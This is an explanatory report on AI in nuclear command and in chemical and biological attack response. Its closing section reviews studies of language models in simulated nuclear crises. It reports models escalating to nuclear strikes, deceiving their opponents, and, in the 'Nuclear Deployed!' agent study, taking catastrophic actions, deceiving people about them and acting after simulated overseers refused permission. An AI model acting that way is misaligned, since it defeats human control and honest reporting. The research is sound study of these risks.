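Russia has also developed an uncrewed nuclear weapon called Poseidon, a very large, nuclear-powered torpedo. Putin announced it in March 2018 as a way to get past American missile defences, and in October 2025 he said that Russia had tested it. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) describe Poseidon as an autonomous underwater vehicle in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), but write that no autonomous nuclear system is thought to be in operation yet.

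Calling Poseidon "autonomous" can mislead. If a person orders it to attack a particular port and its software only navigates there, it has not selected a target, and in that respect it resembles a ballistic missile. But a missile takes about 30 minutes to cross between continents, while a torpedo that travels 5,000 kilometres at 100 km/h takes 50 hours. The two sides could agree on a ceasefire in that time, but it might be impossible to recall the weapon because radio signals barely penetrate seawater. It is not publicly known whether Poseidon can receive a recall order.

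An uncrewed vehicle that patrolled at sea with a nuclear warhead, and whose software determined without human input when war had begun, would be a dead-hand system, meaning one that retaliates automatically. Su and colleagues suggest an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. They add that the ban might have to cover every uncrewed vehicle that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, because states could otherwise evade it by calling their vehicles conventional.

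### What the nuclear states have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some statement in favour of human control. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects the wording of these statements. The last column of the table below is an interpretation of each statement.

| Who and when | Wording | What it covers |
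|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | The decision, its execution and at least some warning and advice |
| United States and China, November 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
| China, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | Weapons, but not clearly warning or advice |
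| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Decisions |
| United States, May 2026 | A human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" | The decision, its execution and at least some warning and advice |
| Russia, 2026 | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" (unofficial translation) | Possibly everything, but without detail |
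| Pakistan, in a reply to the UN | Supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | The decision |

Israel and North Korea are the exceptions. Britain also pledged on its own in June 2022 to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times. Britain, France, Pakistan and the United States endorsed a document from a 2024 summit in South Korea on military AI that repeats the 2022 wording almost exactly.

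Russia's statement is a change from October 2025, when Su and colleagues found that neither Russia nor India had taken a clear official position. But Russia opposes putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not define them. The commander of its missile forces said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons is "currently impractical", which does not rule out doing so later.

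American law adds little to the government's own promise. Congress declared in the defence act for the 2025 fiscal year, which the Arms Control Association quotes, that carrying out a president's decision on nuclear weapons should require "positive human actions", whatever role AI plays. The policy does not cover the information behind that decision. Congress did not pass a stricter bill from 2023 that would have barred the use of government money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous weapons system.

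Some non-nuclear states object to pledges of human control. The United States wanted to include a clause on human control over nuclear weapons in its 2023 political declaration on military AI. According to Su and colleagues, officials from these states feared that the clause would make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate, and the final text did not include it.

In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. It calls for human control and oversight of these systems. The United States and Russia voted against it, and such resolutions do not bind states.

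In July 2026, the Arms Control Association knew of no active talks among the major nuclear states on how to put the principle into practice. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI. The next exchange is due by November. It is unclear whether nuclear command is on the agenda.

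### What the promises leave out

If three officers in a Perimeter bunker make the final choice, humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so the system arguably complies with the American–Chinese statement. But the officers rely on sensors to determine that an attack has happened, that their leaders are probably dead and that the choice is now theirs. The system would be harder to defend under the 2022 wording, because automatic equipment supplies nearly all the information behind the decision.

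In *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, Nazir and Imtiaz (2026) make a similar criticism of the American–Chinese statement. They argue that a promise about the moment of launch does not cover the information that reaches leaders in the minutes before it. A president who sees only a confident but mistaken AI assessment could order a launch without breaking the promise.

The word "informing" in the 2022 statement only partly covers this gap. The three governments have not said which actions are "critical", or whether a person may pass on a summary without checking the raw data.

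Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, point out that there is no simple way to verify any of these commitments. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but they cannot show whether a warning centre runs a neural network. No nuclear state would let a rival inspect its command software, since the inspection could reveal how to disable it. Even if one did, its engineers could install a different program the next day.

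### What a stronger promise could say

Saltini and Pan propose that states limit the probability of an accident instead of prescribing a human in the loop. They take the idea from civil nuclear power. In 1986, the American regulator set a benchmark of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of a reactor's operation, without dictating how reactors should meet it. For nuclear command, they suggest a limit such as one accidental launch in 10 million years.

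Engineers would estimate the risk by following each possible error through the system. In a hypothetical example, once every ten years an AI program reports an attack that is not happening. Backup systems miss 1% of these errors, operators fail to check the original data in 1% of the remaining cases, and leaders launch in 1% of the cases that reach them. This gives one accidental launch in 10 million years, exactly at the limit. But if operators trust the program so much that they skip the check half the time, the risk rises to one launch in 200,000 years.

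The method would force governments to examine the whole chain, including whether their officers really check anything. Its weakness is that it relies on numbers nobody can measure, such as the probability that a president believes a false warning. A government that wanted to use a particular AI system could choose estimates that kept it under the limit. Saltini and Pan accept that the calculation may prove impossible, or that even the lowest achievable risk may be too high. They think the attempt would still be worthwhile because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees.

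A more practical promise would describe procedures, such as an agreement that software may never originate a launch order and that crews must be able to see sensor data separately from any AI assessment. Nazir and Imtiaz favour a rule that unusual inputs slow a warning system down instead of speeding up the alert. An attacker might exploit this by creating anomalies to delay retaliation, so the rule is better suited to countries whose submarines would survive a first strike than to countries that fear losing their whole arsenal.

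A country's own legislature could verify these procedures directly, although rivals still could not. Members of Congress with security clearances can question the officers who run American warning centres and refuse to fund a system that breaks the rules. A detailed national law might therefore restrain a government more than a broad international statement, at least where the legislature can withhold military funding.

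## Chemical, biological and radiological weapons

Nuclear states can promise that a person will decide whether to use nuclear weapons because they claim a right to make that decision. Governments that have joined the chemical and biological weapons treaties have no right to decide to use those weapons, so they have no lawful decision to delegate to a machine. AI can still influence how a government responds to a suspected chemical or biological attack, including, in some countries, whether it retaliates with nuclear weapons.

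### What the treaties ban

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997. Its 193 members have promised "never under any circumstances" to use chemical weapons, even in response to a chemical attack. The treaty allows police to use tear gas and other riot-control agents but bans their use as a method of warfare. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague carries out inspections and investigates alleged attacks.

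The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans states from developing, making or keeping biological weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans their use in war, and the convention's members agreed in 1996 that the convention effectively bans use too. The convention has no inspectorate. Radiological weapons spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. No treaty bans them specifically, although the general law of war would rule out most uses.

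A government that breaks these rules has good reason to hide who gives the orders, but in Syria's case investigators have partly reconstructed the chain of command. The OPCW (2026) concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder on the town of Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016, injuring at least 35 people. By then, Syria's General Command had given field commanders the authority to use chlorine. The head of air force intelligence passed requests to the units that coordinated the delivery and loading of the munitions. The investigators found no sign of a rogue unit, but could not establish who gave the order that day.

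They added that the higher authority always remains responsible too, even after delegating. The same reasoning would presumably apply to a leader who delegated the choice to software.

### Where a mistake costs least

A government that suspects an attack faces four decisions, and a false alarm does much more harm in some of them than in others.

| Decision | What AI could contribute | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of waiting a day |
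|---|---|---|---|
| Is this an attack? | Spot an unusual cluster of illness or sensor readings | Laboratory time and public fear | More people exposed |
| How can we protect people? | Forecast the spread and allocate drugs and hospital beds | Unnecessary treatment or evacuation | Possibly many deaths |
| Who did it? | Compare samples, images and documents with known sources | An accusation against the wrong state or person | Usually small |
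| Should we retaliate? | Summarise evidence and propose options | War with the wrong country | Usually small |

The case for using AI is strongest in decisions about protecting people. Antibiotics can prevent inhaled anthrax if people take them before they fall ill, and a short course does little harm to someone who did not need it. The case is weaker for retaliation, because a mistake could start a war and the government can usually wait before responding.

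### Whether anyone has attacked

Satellites can detect a missile's exhaust within about a minute. Nerve agents also act within minutes, but people who inhale anthrax usually fall ill days or sometimes weeks later, after the attacker has left. Radiation can also be slow to recognise. In 1987, scavengers in Goiânia, Brazil, broke open an abandoned radiotherapy machine. About two weeks passed before a physicist identified radiation as the cause of illnesses that some doctors had taken for a tropical disease.

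A biological attack can be mistaken for a natural outbreak. In 1984, 751 people in The Dalles, Oregon, caught salmonella after members of a religious commune contaminated restaurant salad bars. Health officials blamed poor hygiene among food handlers, and the contamination was found to be deliberate only a year later, when the commune's leader accused his own followers. Natural substances can also be mistaken for weapons. In 1981, the United States publicly accused the Soviet Union, its main nuclear rival, of supplying toxin weapons that fell as "yellow rain" in South-East Asia. Independent scientists later found that many of the samples consisted largely of bee droppings, and most outside specialists now reject the evidence for the accusation.

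Sensors for biological attacks can be slow and misleading. BioWatch, an American network that samples city air for dangerous microbes, raised 149 alarms between 2003 and 2014, and none came from an attack, according to the US Government Accountability Office. Many were correct only in the narrow sense that the sampler had detected genetic material, which came from harmless relatives of the microbes or from natural sources. Results also take 12 to 36 hours because technicians have to collect and test the filters.

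### AI and outbreaks

Software that scans news reports, health records or internet searches can give earlier notice of disease outbreaks. HealthMap, an automated system at Boston Children's Hospital, issued an alert about pneumonia in Wuhan on 30 December 2019, but gave the event only a middling rating for seriousness. ProMED, a network run by human specialists, sent a more detailed alert about half an hour later.

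Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu levels from people's searches, is a better test because its estimates can be compared with official figures over several years. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer et al., 2014) found that the estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Google Flu Trends had also missed the first wave of the 2009 pandemic, which began outside the usual flu season. The model is old and fairly simple, and newer ones may do much better. But an attack, like that first wave, would differ from the seasons in a model's training data.

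Attacks are so rare that most alarms would be false, as with missile warning. Suppose a health agency monitors 1,000 districts, and its software wrongly flags each one on 0.1% of days. That is an average of one false alarm a day, or about 3,650 in ten years. If the software also detects one real biological attack in that time, only about one alarm in 3,650 is for an attack, not counting correct alarms for natural outbreaks. This may be acceptable for public health, since somebody can look into one alarm a day, but it would be a terrible basis for deciding that a war has begun.

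An outbreak detector can flag an unusual number of pneumonia cases in a city, but a president would also ask whether someone caused them deliberately. To estimate that, a model would need examples of deliberate outbreaks, and only a handful have been confirmed.

### Who did it

The investigation of the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people in the United States, took almost seven years. The FBI first focused on the scientist Steven Hatfill, whom it later cleared. In 2008, it concluded that another scientist, Bruce Ivins, had sent the letters. He had died by suicide before prosecutors could charge him. In 2011, a National Academy of Sciences panel found that the genetic evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from.

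Machine learning may help identify which laboratory engineered an organism, because laboratories have habits in how they design DNA. Nielsen and Voigt (2018), in *Deep learning to predict the lab-of-origin of engineered DNA*, trained a neural network on about 42,000 sequences from 2,230 laboratories. The network's top prediction was correct 48% of the time, and the correct laboratory was among its top ten predictions 70% of the time. Alley and colleagues (2020) raised the accuracy of the top prediction to about 70% in *A machine learning toolkit for genetic engineering attribution to facilitate biosecurity*.

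These results are impressive given thousands of candidate laboratories, and a list of ten would help an investigator. But the sequences came from a public repository where laboratories had openly shared their work. A secret weapons programme would not be in it, so a model that can only choose among known laboratories would name an innocent one. An attacker could also imitate another laboratory's habits or use a natural strain.

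The Kafr Zeita case relied on more ordinary software. An expert simulated a falling cylinder over 40,000 times and kept the runs that matched the speed and angle of the impact. Only a helicopter or a low, fast aeroplane fitted those runs, and 20 witnesses had seen or heard a helicopter. The OPCW team then considered 13 airbases within range and eliminated all but one.

The team also tested whether someone had staged the attack to incriminate the government. One of its arguments against this was that the munition had a new design, which later became standard in Syrian chlorine attacks. A forger would probably have copied an earlier design.

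All this took until January 2026, more than nine years after the attack. Faster software would have saved little of that time, because the OPCW's fact-finding mission did not report on the incident until 2022, the attribution team did not begin work until 2024, and Syria did not cooperate with the team until Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024.

### Tear gas from drones in Ukraine

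Russian drones drop gas grenades into dugouts and trenches to drive soldiers into the open, where artillery or other drones can hit them, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Chemical weapons*. Russia denies using chemical weapons. In May 2024, the OPCW still called the allegations "insufficiently substantiated", according to Chemistry World's *OPCW confirms Russia likely used riot control agent CS gas in Ukraine*.

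In November 2024, the OPCW (2024) reported that two laboratories working separately had found the tear gas CS in a grenade and soil from a Ukrainian trench. In February, a second report by the OPCW (2025) confirmed CS in grenades from several dugouts.

The OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (2025) gives the fullest account of a drone incident. On 28 February 2025, a Ukrainian border guard near the village of Mariivka intercepted the video feed of an approaching first-person-view drone. He recognised local power lines on his screen and warned his commander, who shot at the drone from about 30 metres. It crashed and burned near their dugout. Two grenades lay beside it, and laboratories found CS or its breakdown products in both. The report does not identify who launched the drone.

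The first investigation to do that for any such attack appeared in November 2026. Ukraine led it, with help from the OPCW, and examined the September 2024 incident that had produced the first laboratory finding. *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops* (Quell, 2026) reports that investigators found a video on a pro-Russian Telegram channel that they say shows the drone dropping the grenade. UNN's *Ukraine has submitted to the States Parties to the Convention the results* reports that Ukraine also says it traced such grenades from a Russian state factory to an arsenal and then to units at the front.

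Russia's representative at the OPCW called the Telegram channel fake and said nobody could verify the origin of the documents, according to TASS's *Russian experts could evaluate Kiev's report on chemical incidents if warranted*. His objection affects the evidence about who dropped the grenade, but not the laboratory results. The OPCW's staff confirmed that the report's methods met their standards, according to the British Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. This supports the report, but it is not an independent finding against Russia. Ukraine (2025) had asked the OPCW to set up a body that could identify perpetrators, and 34 countries and the European Union called for perpetrators to be identified in November 2026, according to Reuters' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*.

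Russia in turn accuses Ukraine of using riot-control agents and the choking agent chloropicrin, according to TASS's *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has no basis*. Ukraine has told the OPCW that its forces do not use riot-control agents in the war.

There is less public evidence for the use of chloropicrin than of CS. In July 2025, Dutch and German intelligence services said that Russia was using chloropicrin, that the use of both agents had become standard practice, and that Russia's military leadership supported this. The services did not publish their evidence, and the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russia further intensifies its use of chemical weapons in Ukraine* (2025) does not mention drones. Reuters reported in *Russian use of chemical weapons against Ukraine 'widespread', Dutch defence minister says* (2025) that it could not verify the use of banned chemicals by either side.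 The OPCW's laboratories have confirmed only riot-control agents.

The scale is also uncertain. Ukraine counted more than 9,000 chemical attacks by July 2025. Ukraine (2026) put the number above 12,500 in March, and the count passed 14,000 by November. If these round numbers are accurate, the rate fell from roughly 440 attacks a month between July and March to roughly 190 a month between March and November. The totals include chemical munitions that were not delivered by drones, and the OPCW has tested samples from only a handful of incidents. Ukraine says soldiers needed medical care in about 3,000 cases. By July 2025, it had attributed at least three deaths directly to the chemicals, although more soldiers died from conventional weapons after the gas drove them out of cover.

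None of the published findings indicates that software chose a target or took part in the decision to use gas. The video feed at Mariivka suggests but does not prove that a pilot was flying the drone, because a drone with guidance software can also transmit video. The OPCW tested the wreck for chemicals and identified its main parts but did not study it further, so it could not have ruled out such software.

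### If the drone chose its own target

Nobody has documented an autonomous drone attacking with a chemical, biological or radiological payload. Such an attack would differ in its practical consequences from one by a piloted drone, but it would be just as illegal, because the bans do not depend on who or what selects the target.

A drone that transmits nothing would leave investigators without evidence such as the intercepted feed at Mariivka or the footage of the September 2024 drop. It would also need fewer people, so there would be fewer witnesses, although somebody would still have to supply the payload and launch the drone.

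An autonomous drone would also have no pilot who could refuse an illegal order. A recognition error could harm more people than it would with a conventional weapon, because gas drifts beyond the object the software targeted. A confidence threshold for identifying a vehicle does not account for people downwind of it.

### Nuclear retaliation

American policy leaves open a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks. According to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*, the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review departed from the 2010 review by saying that the "extreme circumstances" in which the United States might consider nuclear use could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". The 2022 review kept the option open. Pentagon officials confirmed in August 2026 that this policy would not change, according to Liang's (2026) *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical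 Weapons Push*. A biological attack that killed very many people could presumably qualify, but the use of tear gas in a trench would not.

Russia's 2024 doctrine allows nuclear use in response to any weapons of mass destruction. Since 2003, India has reserved the option to use nuclear weapons in response to major chemical or biological attacks. Britain says it could review its assurances to non-nuclear states if such threats made it necessary. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first.

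Defenders of this ambiguity argue that it deters attacks that conventional threats might not deter. But it could also make a nuclear decision depend on attribution, which is slower and less certain than missile warning. Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that an outbreak is deliberate, and software estimates a 70% chance that, if it is, a particular country's laboratory made the agent. The chance that this country attacked them is then 14%. A briefing that mentions only the "70% match" would make the case look five times as strong.

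Governments may not wait for a formal finding before they act. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian government sites a week after the chlorine attack on Douma in April 2018. Nearly five years later, in January 2023, the OPCW's attribution team reached the same conclusion as the three governments and formally blamed the Syrian air force.

The pressure to act in such a case is mostly political. Unlike a president who fears losing missiles in their silos, a leader responding to an outbreak loses no weapons by waiting for another laboratory result, so the military argument for fast software hardly applies unless further attacks seem likely. However, the Pentagon's current review is expected to recommend more limited nuclear options. Liang writes that this probably means more short-range, lower-yield weapons, which could make a nuclear reply to a chemical or biological attack seem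 more proportionate.

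## How language models choose in simulated nuclear and other CBRN crises

A government facing a nuclear threat or a suspected biological attack could ask a large language model (LLM) to set out its options and recommend one. LLMs already run on American classified networks. Most of the nuclear states' pledges of human control cover the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not the advice behind it. There seem to be no public tests of how the military's own systems would advise in a nuclear crisis, so the evidence comes from researchers who put commercial models into simulated crises.

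In most of these experiments, researchers write a prompt that gives the model the role of a state's leader or adviser, describes the crisis and lists the possible actions. The model replies with a choice and usually a reason. A one-off test ends there, but in a war game a program works out the consequences, adds them to the prompt and prompts the model again for its next move.

### Early war games

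In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues simulated eight nations over 14 days. In each run, one model played all eight nations, and each nation chose daily from 27 actions ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. The simulations began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no conflict. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-4-Base, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2, and ran each simulation ten times.

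All five models escalated at some point, even in games that began without a conflict, and they occasionally chose nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base escalated most and was the only model trained without reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give answers like the ones they prefer. This suggests that RLHF makes models more restrained, but one model without RLHF is weak evidence.

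In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted when details of the scenario changed. The study is valuable for its comparison with people, because the nuclear experiments of 2026 had no human players. But developers have replaced the models used in both 2024 studies several times since, so the results are weak evidence of how current models behave.

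### A nuclear crisis between two models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One state had more warheads and better technology, while the other had a much larger army and a leader known for dramatic gestures. The two states loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

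On every turn, each model first assessed the situation and its opponent, then predicted the opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal of what it would do and a private action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne scored each option from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions.

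The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game. The table shows how far each model escalated. Each model played 14 times, counting its game against itself twice.

| Model | Signalled with nuclear weapons | Reached the level of tactical nuclear use | Reached the level of threats against cities | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
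| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | Never |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | Once, by choice |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | Twice, both through simulated accidents |

Press reports on the study quoted a figure of 95%, which the paper uses in two ways. Payne first says that in 95% of games both sides made nuclear signals, such as announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. He later says that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of games. Both can be right, since 95% is 20 of the 21 games and the second figure includes games in which only one side used them. The one game without tactical use was GPT-5.2's game against itself, which lasted 40 turns without either side going beyond signals.

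However, the figures for tactical use probably include some games in which no state used a tactical nuclear weapon. On Payne's scale, a threat to destroy cities scores 850 and a tactical nuclear strike scores 450, so a model that made the threat without firing a nuclear weapon would still count as having reached the tactical level. Payne mentions three cases in which a state made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

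Nuclear threats and strikes rarely made the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of the nuclear-level actions and after 18% (14% in an appendix) of those at the tactical level or above. The models also deceived each other. Claude did what it had signalled 84% of the time when the stakes were low, but when they were higher it usually went further than it had said it would.

### Concessions, deadlines and accidents

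No model chose any of the eight concessions, not even a symbolic gesture of restraint. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which the models did 45 times, in about 7% of their decisions. Payne suggests that the models' training may make concessions unlikely, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to a state's reputation.

The game's rules may be a simpler explanation for why the models didn't concede. A side that conceded while its rival attacked would lose territory and get no credit for the lives it saved. Several prompts also included warnings that backing down would lead allies to defect or other rivals to attack. A human player trying to win might not have conceded either.

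GPT-5.2 escalated more and won more often when the scenario had a deadline. Without one, it reached the tactical nuclear level in one game out of six and lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it reached that level in all eight games and won six. In one of them, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weak resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened to destroy Claude's cities and won. In another, on the last turn of a contest over minerals, GPT-5.2 wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", and ordered a tactical strike.

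Payne concludes that a model that seems safe without time pressure may be dangerous with it, which is a good reason to test models both ways. But the experiment can't show that the deadlines caused the change in behavior, because the scenarios with deadlines also had different stories. In one, the model read that the enemy was about to launch a massive nuclear strike and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, it read that defeat would destroy the country's independence and that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges this, but thinks the models behaved consistently enough across scenarios for time pressure to be the likelier cause. Running the same story with and without a deadline would show whether the deadline caused the change.

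All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately, by the fourth turn of the scenario about an imminent enemy strike. The other two cases involved GPT-5.2 and a rule about accidents. Whenever a model took a nuclear-level action, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the program would replace it with something one to three steps more extreme. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and several tactical strikes in the other, and the program turned both into attacks on cities. (Some of the paper's footnotes say that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war, but the main text is clear that it did not.)

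The rule on accidents represents a real danger, since a unit may misunderstand an order or fire without one. But accidents in the simulation could only make the crisis worse, while a real mistake might also stop an attack. The two cases therefore show how risky it was to come within a few steps of all-out war in this game. They are not evidence that GPT-5.2 would order all-out war.

### Single questions about real countries

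Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, published a much larger test in August 2026. Specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios. In 76 of them, a nuclear-armed state must decide how far to escalate. The rest concern arms control, whether to build nuclear weapons and how to stop others from building them. The researchers varied which real country made the decision and added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers.

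In the escalation scenarios, the models chose among five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, and using nuclear force. The share of answers that chose a nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE, from China's Baidu, to 23% for GLM, from China's Zhipu. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Picking at random would have led to a nuclear option 40% of the time and nuclear use 20% of the time.

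It is hard to say whether 8% or 23% is too high without expert answers to the same questions. In some of the scenarios, a specialist might also recommend a nuclear threat. Jensen and colleagues set no correct answers because experts disagree about such decisions too.

The models gave the same answer in all five runs of an escalation prompt only 43% of the time, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is less erratic than it may sound, because a model that gave its most common answer 84% of the time on every prompt would give it in all five runs on only about 42% of prompts. More worryingly, on 24% of the escalation prompts a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Consistency didn't guarantee restraint, since Gemini was the most consistent model and also chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9%.

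The answers also depended on which country the models were deciding for. On average, the models chose nuclear options 31% of the time for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and about 10% for the United States. This isn't necessarily bias, because some of these states do threaten early nuclear use. In a follow-up check, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

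Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike increased the rate by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The rate did not change significantly for the other five models.

A model's behaviour in a crisis did not reliably predict its other advice. Gemini chose not to escalate in 58% of its answers, more often than any other model, but refused to cooperate on arms control in 69%. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, yet it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. All eight models almost always advised states not to build nuclear weapons.

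Limiting models to fixed options may have distorted some of these results. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 19% of escalation answers and in 14 of 24 answers on arms control. All 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions, but the original options were only to cooperate or not.

### The same question in Japanese

The language of a prompt can also change a model's answer. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested nine models on the last round of a contest between two invented countries, Alpha and Beta, over a resource called oranium. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, and Beta could not retaliate. According to the prompt, Alpha's leaders expected the model to win, and a launch would win the contest immediately. The prompt didn't mention civilians or ethics.

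Alpha was losing in one version, level with Beta in another and far ahead in the third. Touchent ran each version 30 times per model and language. The table gives the share of runs in which each model launched, for five of the nine models.

| Model | Losing: English / Japanese | Level: English / Japanese | Far ahead: English / Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% / 43% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
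| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% / 90% | 93% / 17% | 40% / 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% / 0% | 33% / 0% | 7% / 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 53% / 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 93% | 100% / 97% |

The three Claude models were much more restrained in Japanese, as was Gemini 3.1 Pro when it was far ahead. The other five models launched in most runs in every language. Touchent suggests that Japanese texts about nuclear weapons, which the models presumably learned from, focus more on victims. The models' written reasoning partly supports this. When Sonnet was far ahead, 80% of its Japanese answers used words about morality, human suffering or excessive force, compared with 43% of its English ones.

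Models were sometimes less safe in other languages than in English. When Alpha was far ahead, Gemini 3.1 Pro launched in every French and Portuguese run but in only 53% of English runs. When the two sides were level, Opus never launched in English but launched in 30% of Portuguese runs.

In a further test, a seemingly harmless instruction greatly changed how often Sonnet launched. With Alpha far ahead, Sonnet launched in 40% of runs when given an English prompt with no instruction about language. Telling it to do all its analysis in English raised this to 93%, while telling it to analyse the same prompt in Japanese produced launches in 37% of runs. Much of the difference between 93% and 37% comes from the added sentence about English, because 37% is almost the same as the 40% without either instruction. Touchent interprets the difference as a large effect of the language of reasoning.

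Claude Opus 4.6 also translated the prompts, and slight changes in tone could have affected the answers. Translation can't explain the result with the English prompt, and it could explain why Gemini's answers changed in the same direction only if the translated prompts were milder than the English one.

### Cheap ways to reduce escalation

Wording can make a model more cautious as well as more aggressive. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated the game with eight nations, starting without a conflict, and tried two simple changes: lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is, and telling the model to write down its thoughts before it acted.

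| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature of 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature of 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature of 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Think about balancing goals and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Think about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Adding a 50-word summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8%, so making the model apply an idea seems to work better than just supplying it. Nuclear actions fell to zero with the prompt about de-escalation, but they were already rare without it, at 0.08 per nation per game, or about six across all ten games.

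Elbaum and Panter argue that calls to restrict language models in national security are therefore premature. Their evidence is too narrow to support this conclusion, because they tested only one small model, Mistral-7B. They chose it as a hard case because it had little safety training, but a fix that works on a small model may not work on a larger one. Escalation also continued to grow over the 14 days, though more slowly. The experiment did not measure whether the nations achieved their goals, so it is unclear whether the more peaceful advice was better or worse.

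Lowering the temperature also makes a model's most likely answer even more likely, so it reduces escalation only if that answer is mild. In Touchent's test, one model launched in 93% of runs, and it would probably launch in nearly all of them at a lower temperature.

### Agents in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios

Most of these experiments concern nuclear weapons or conventional war. In *Nuclear Deployed!*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) covered the wider group of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. They ran 14,400 simulations with 12 models acting as LLM agents, which carry out a task over several steps and can take actions rather than only answer a question.

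Developers usually train models to be helpful, harmless and honest, and the researchers built scenarios in which these goals conflict. For example, a catastrophic action might be the quickest way for an agent to complete its task. According to a later survey, *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025), agents sometimes took catastrophic actions and deceived people about them, and models with stronger reasoning were often more likely to do so. Some agents also took the catastrophic action after the simulated people in charge had refused permission.

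The finding about reasoning suggests that a more capable model is not necessarily a safer adviser, though people might expect it to be. In these tests, better reasoning may have just made a model more effective at pursuing the task and finding arguments for an extreme step. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out such behaviour, so the results show that it can occur but not how often it would in ordinary use. Much less evidence has been published about how models would advise on a chemical or biological attack than on a nuclear crisis.

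### Why the results differ so much

GPT-5.2 took part in three of the 2026 experiments, and its results range from great caution to launching every time.

| Experiment | GPT-5.2's situation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Leads a nuclear power against another | Reached the tactical nuclear level in 1 of 6 games |
| Payne, with a deadline | The same, with different crises | Reached the tactical nuclear level in 8 of 8 games |
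| Jensen and colleagues | Answers one question about a real country | Chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
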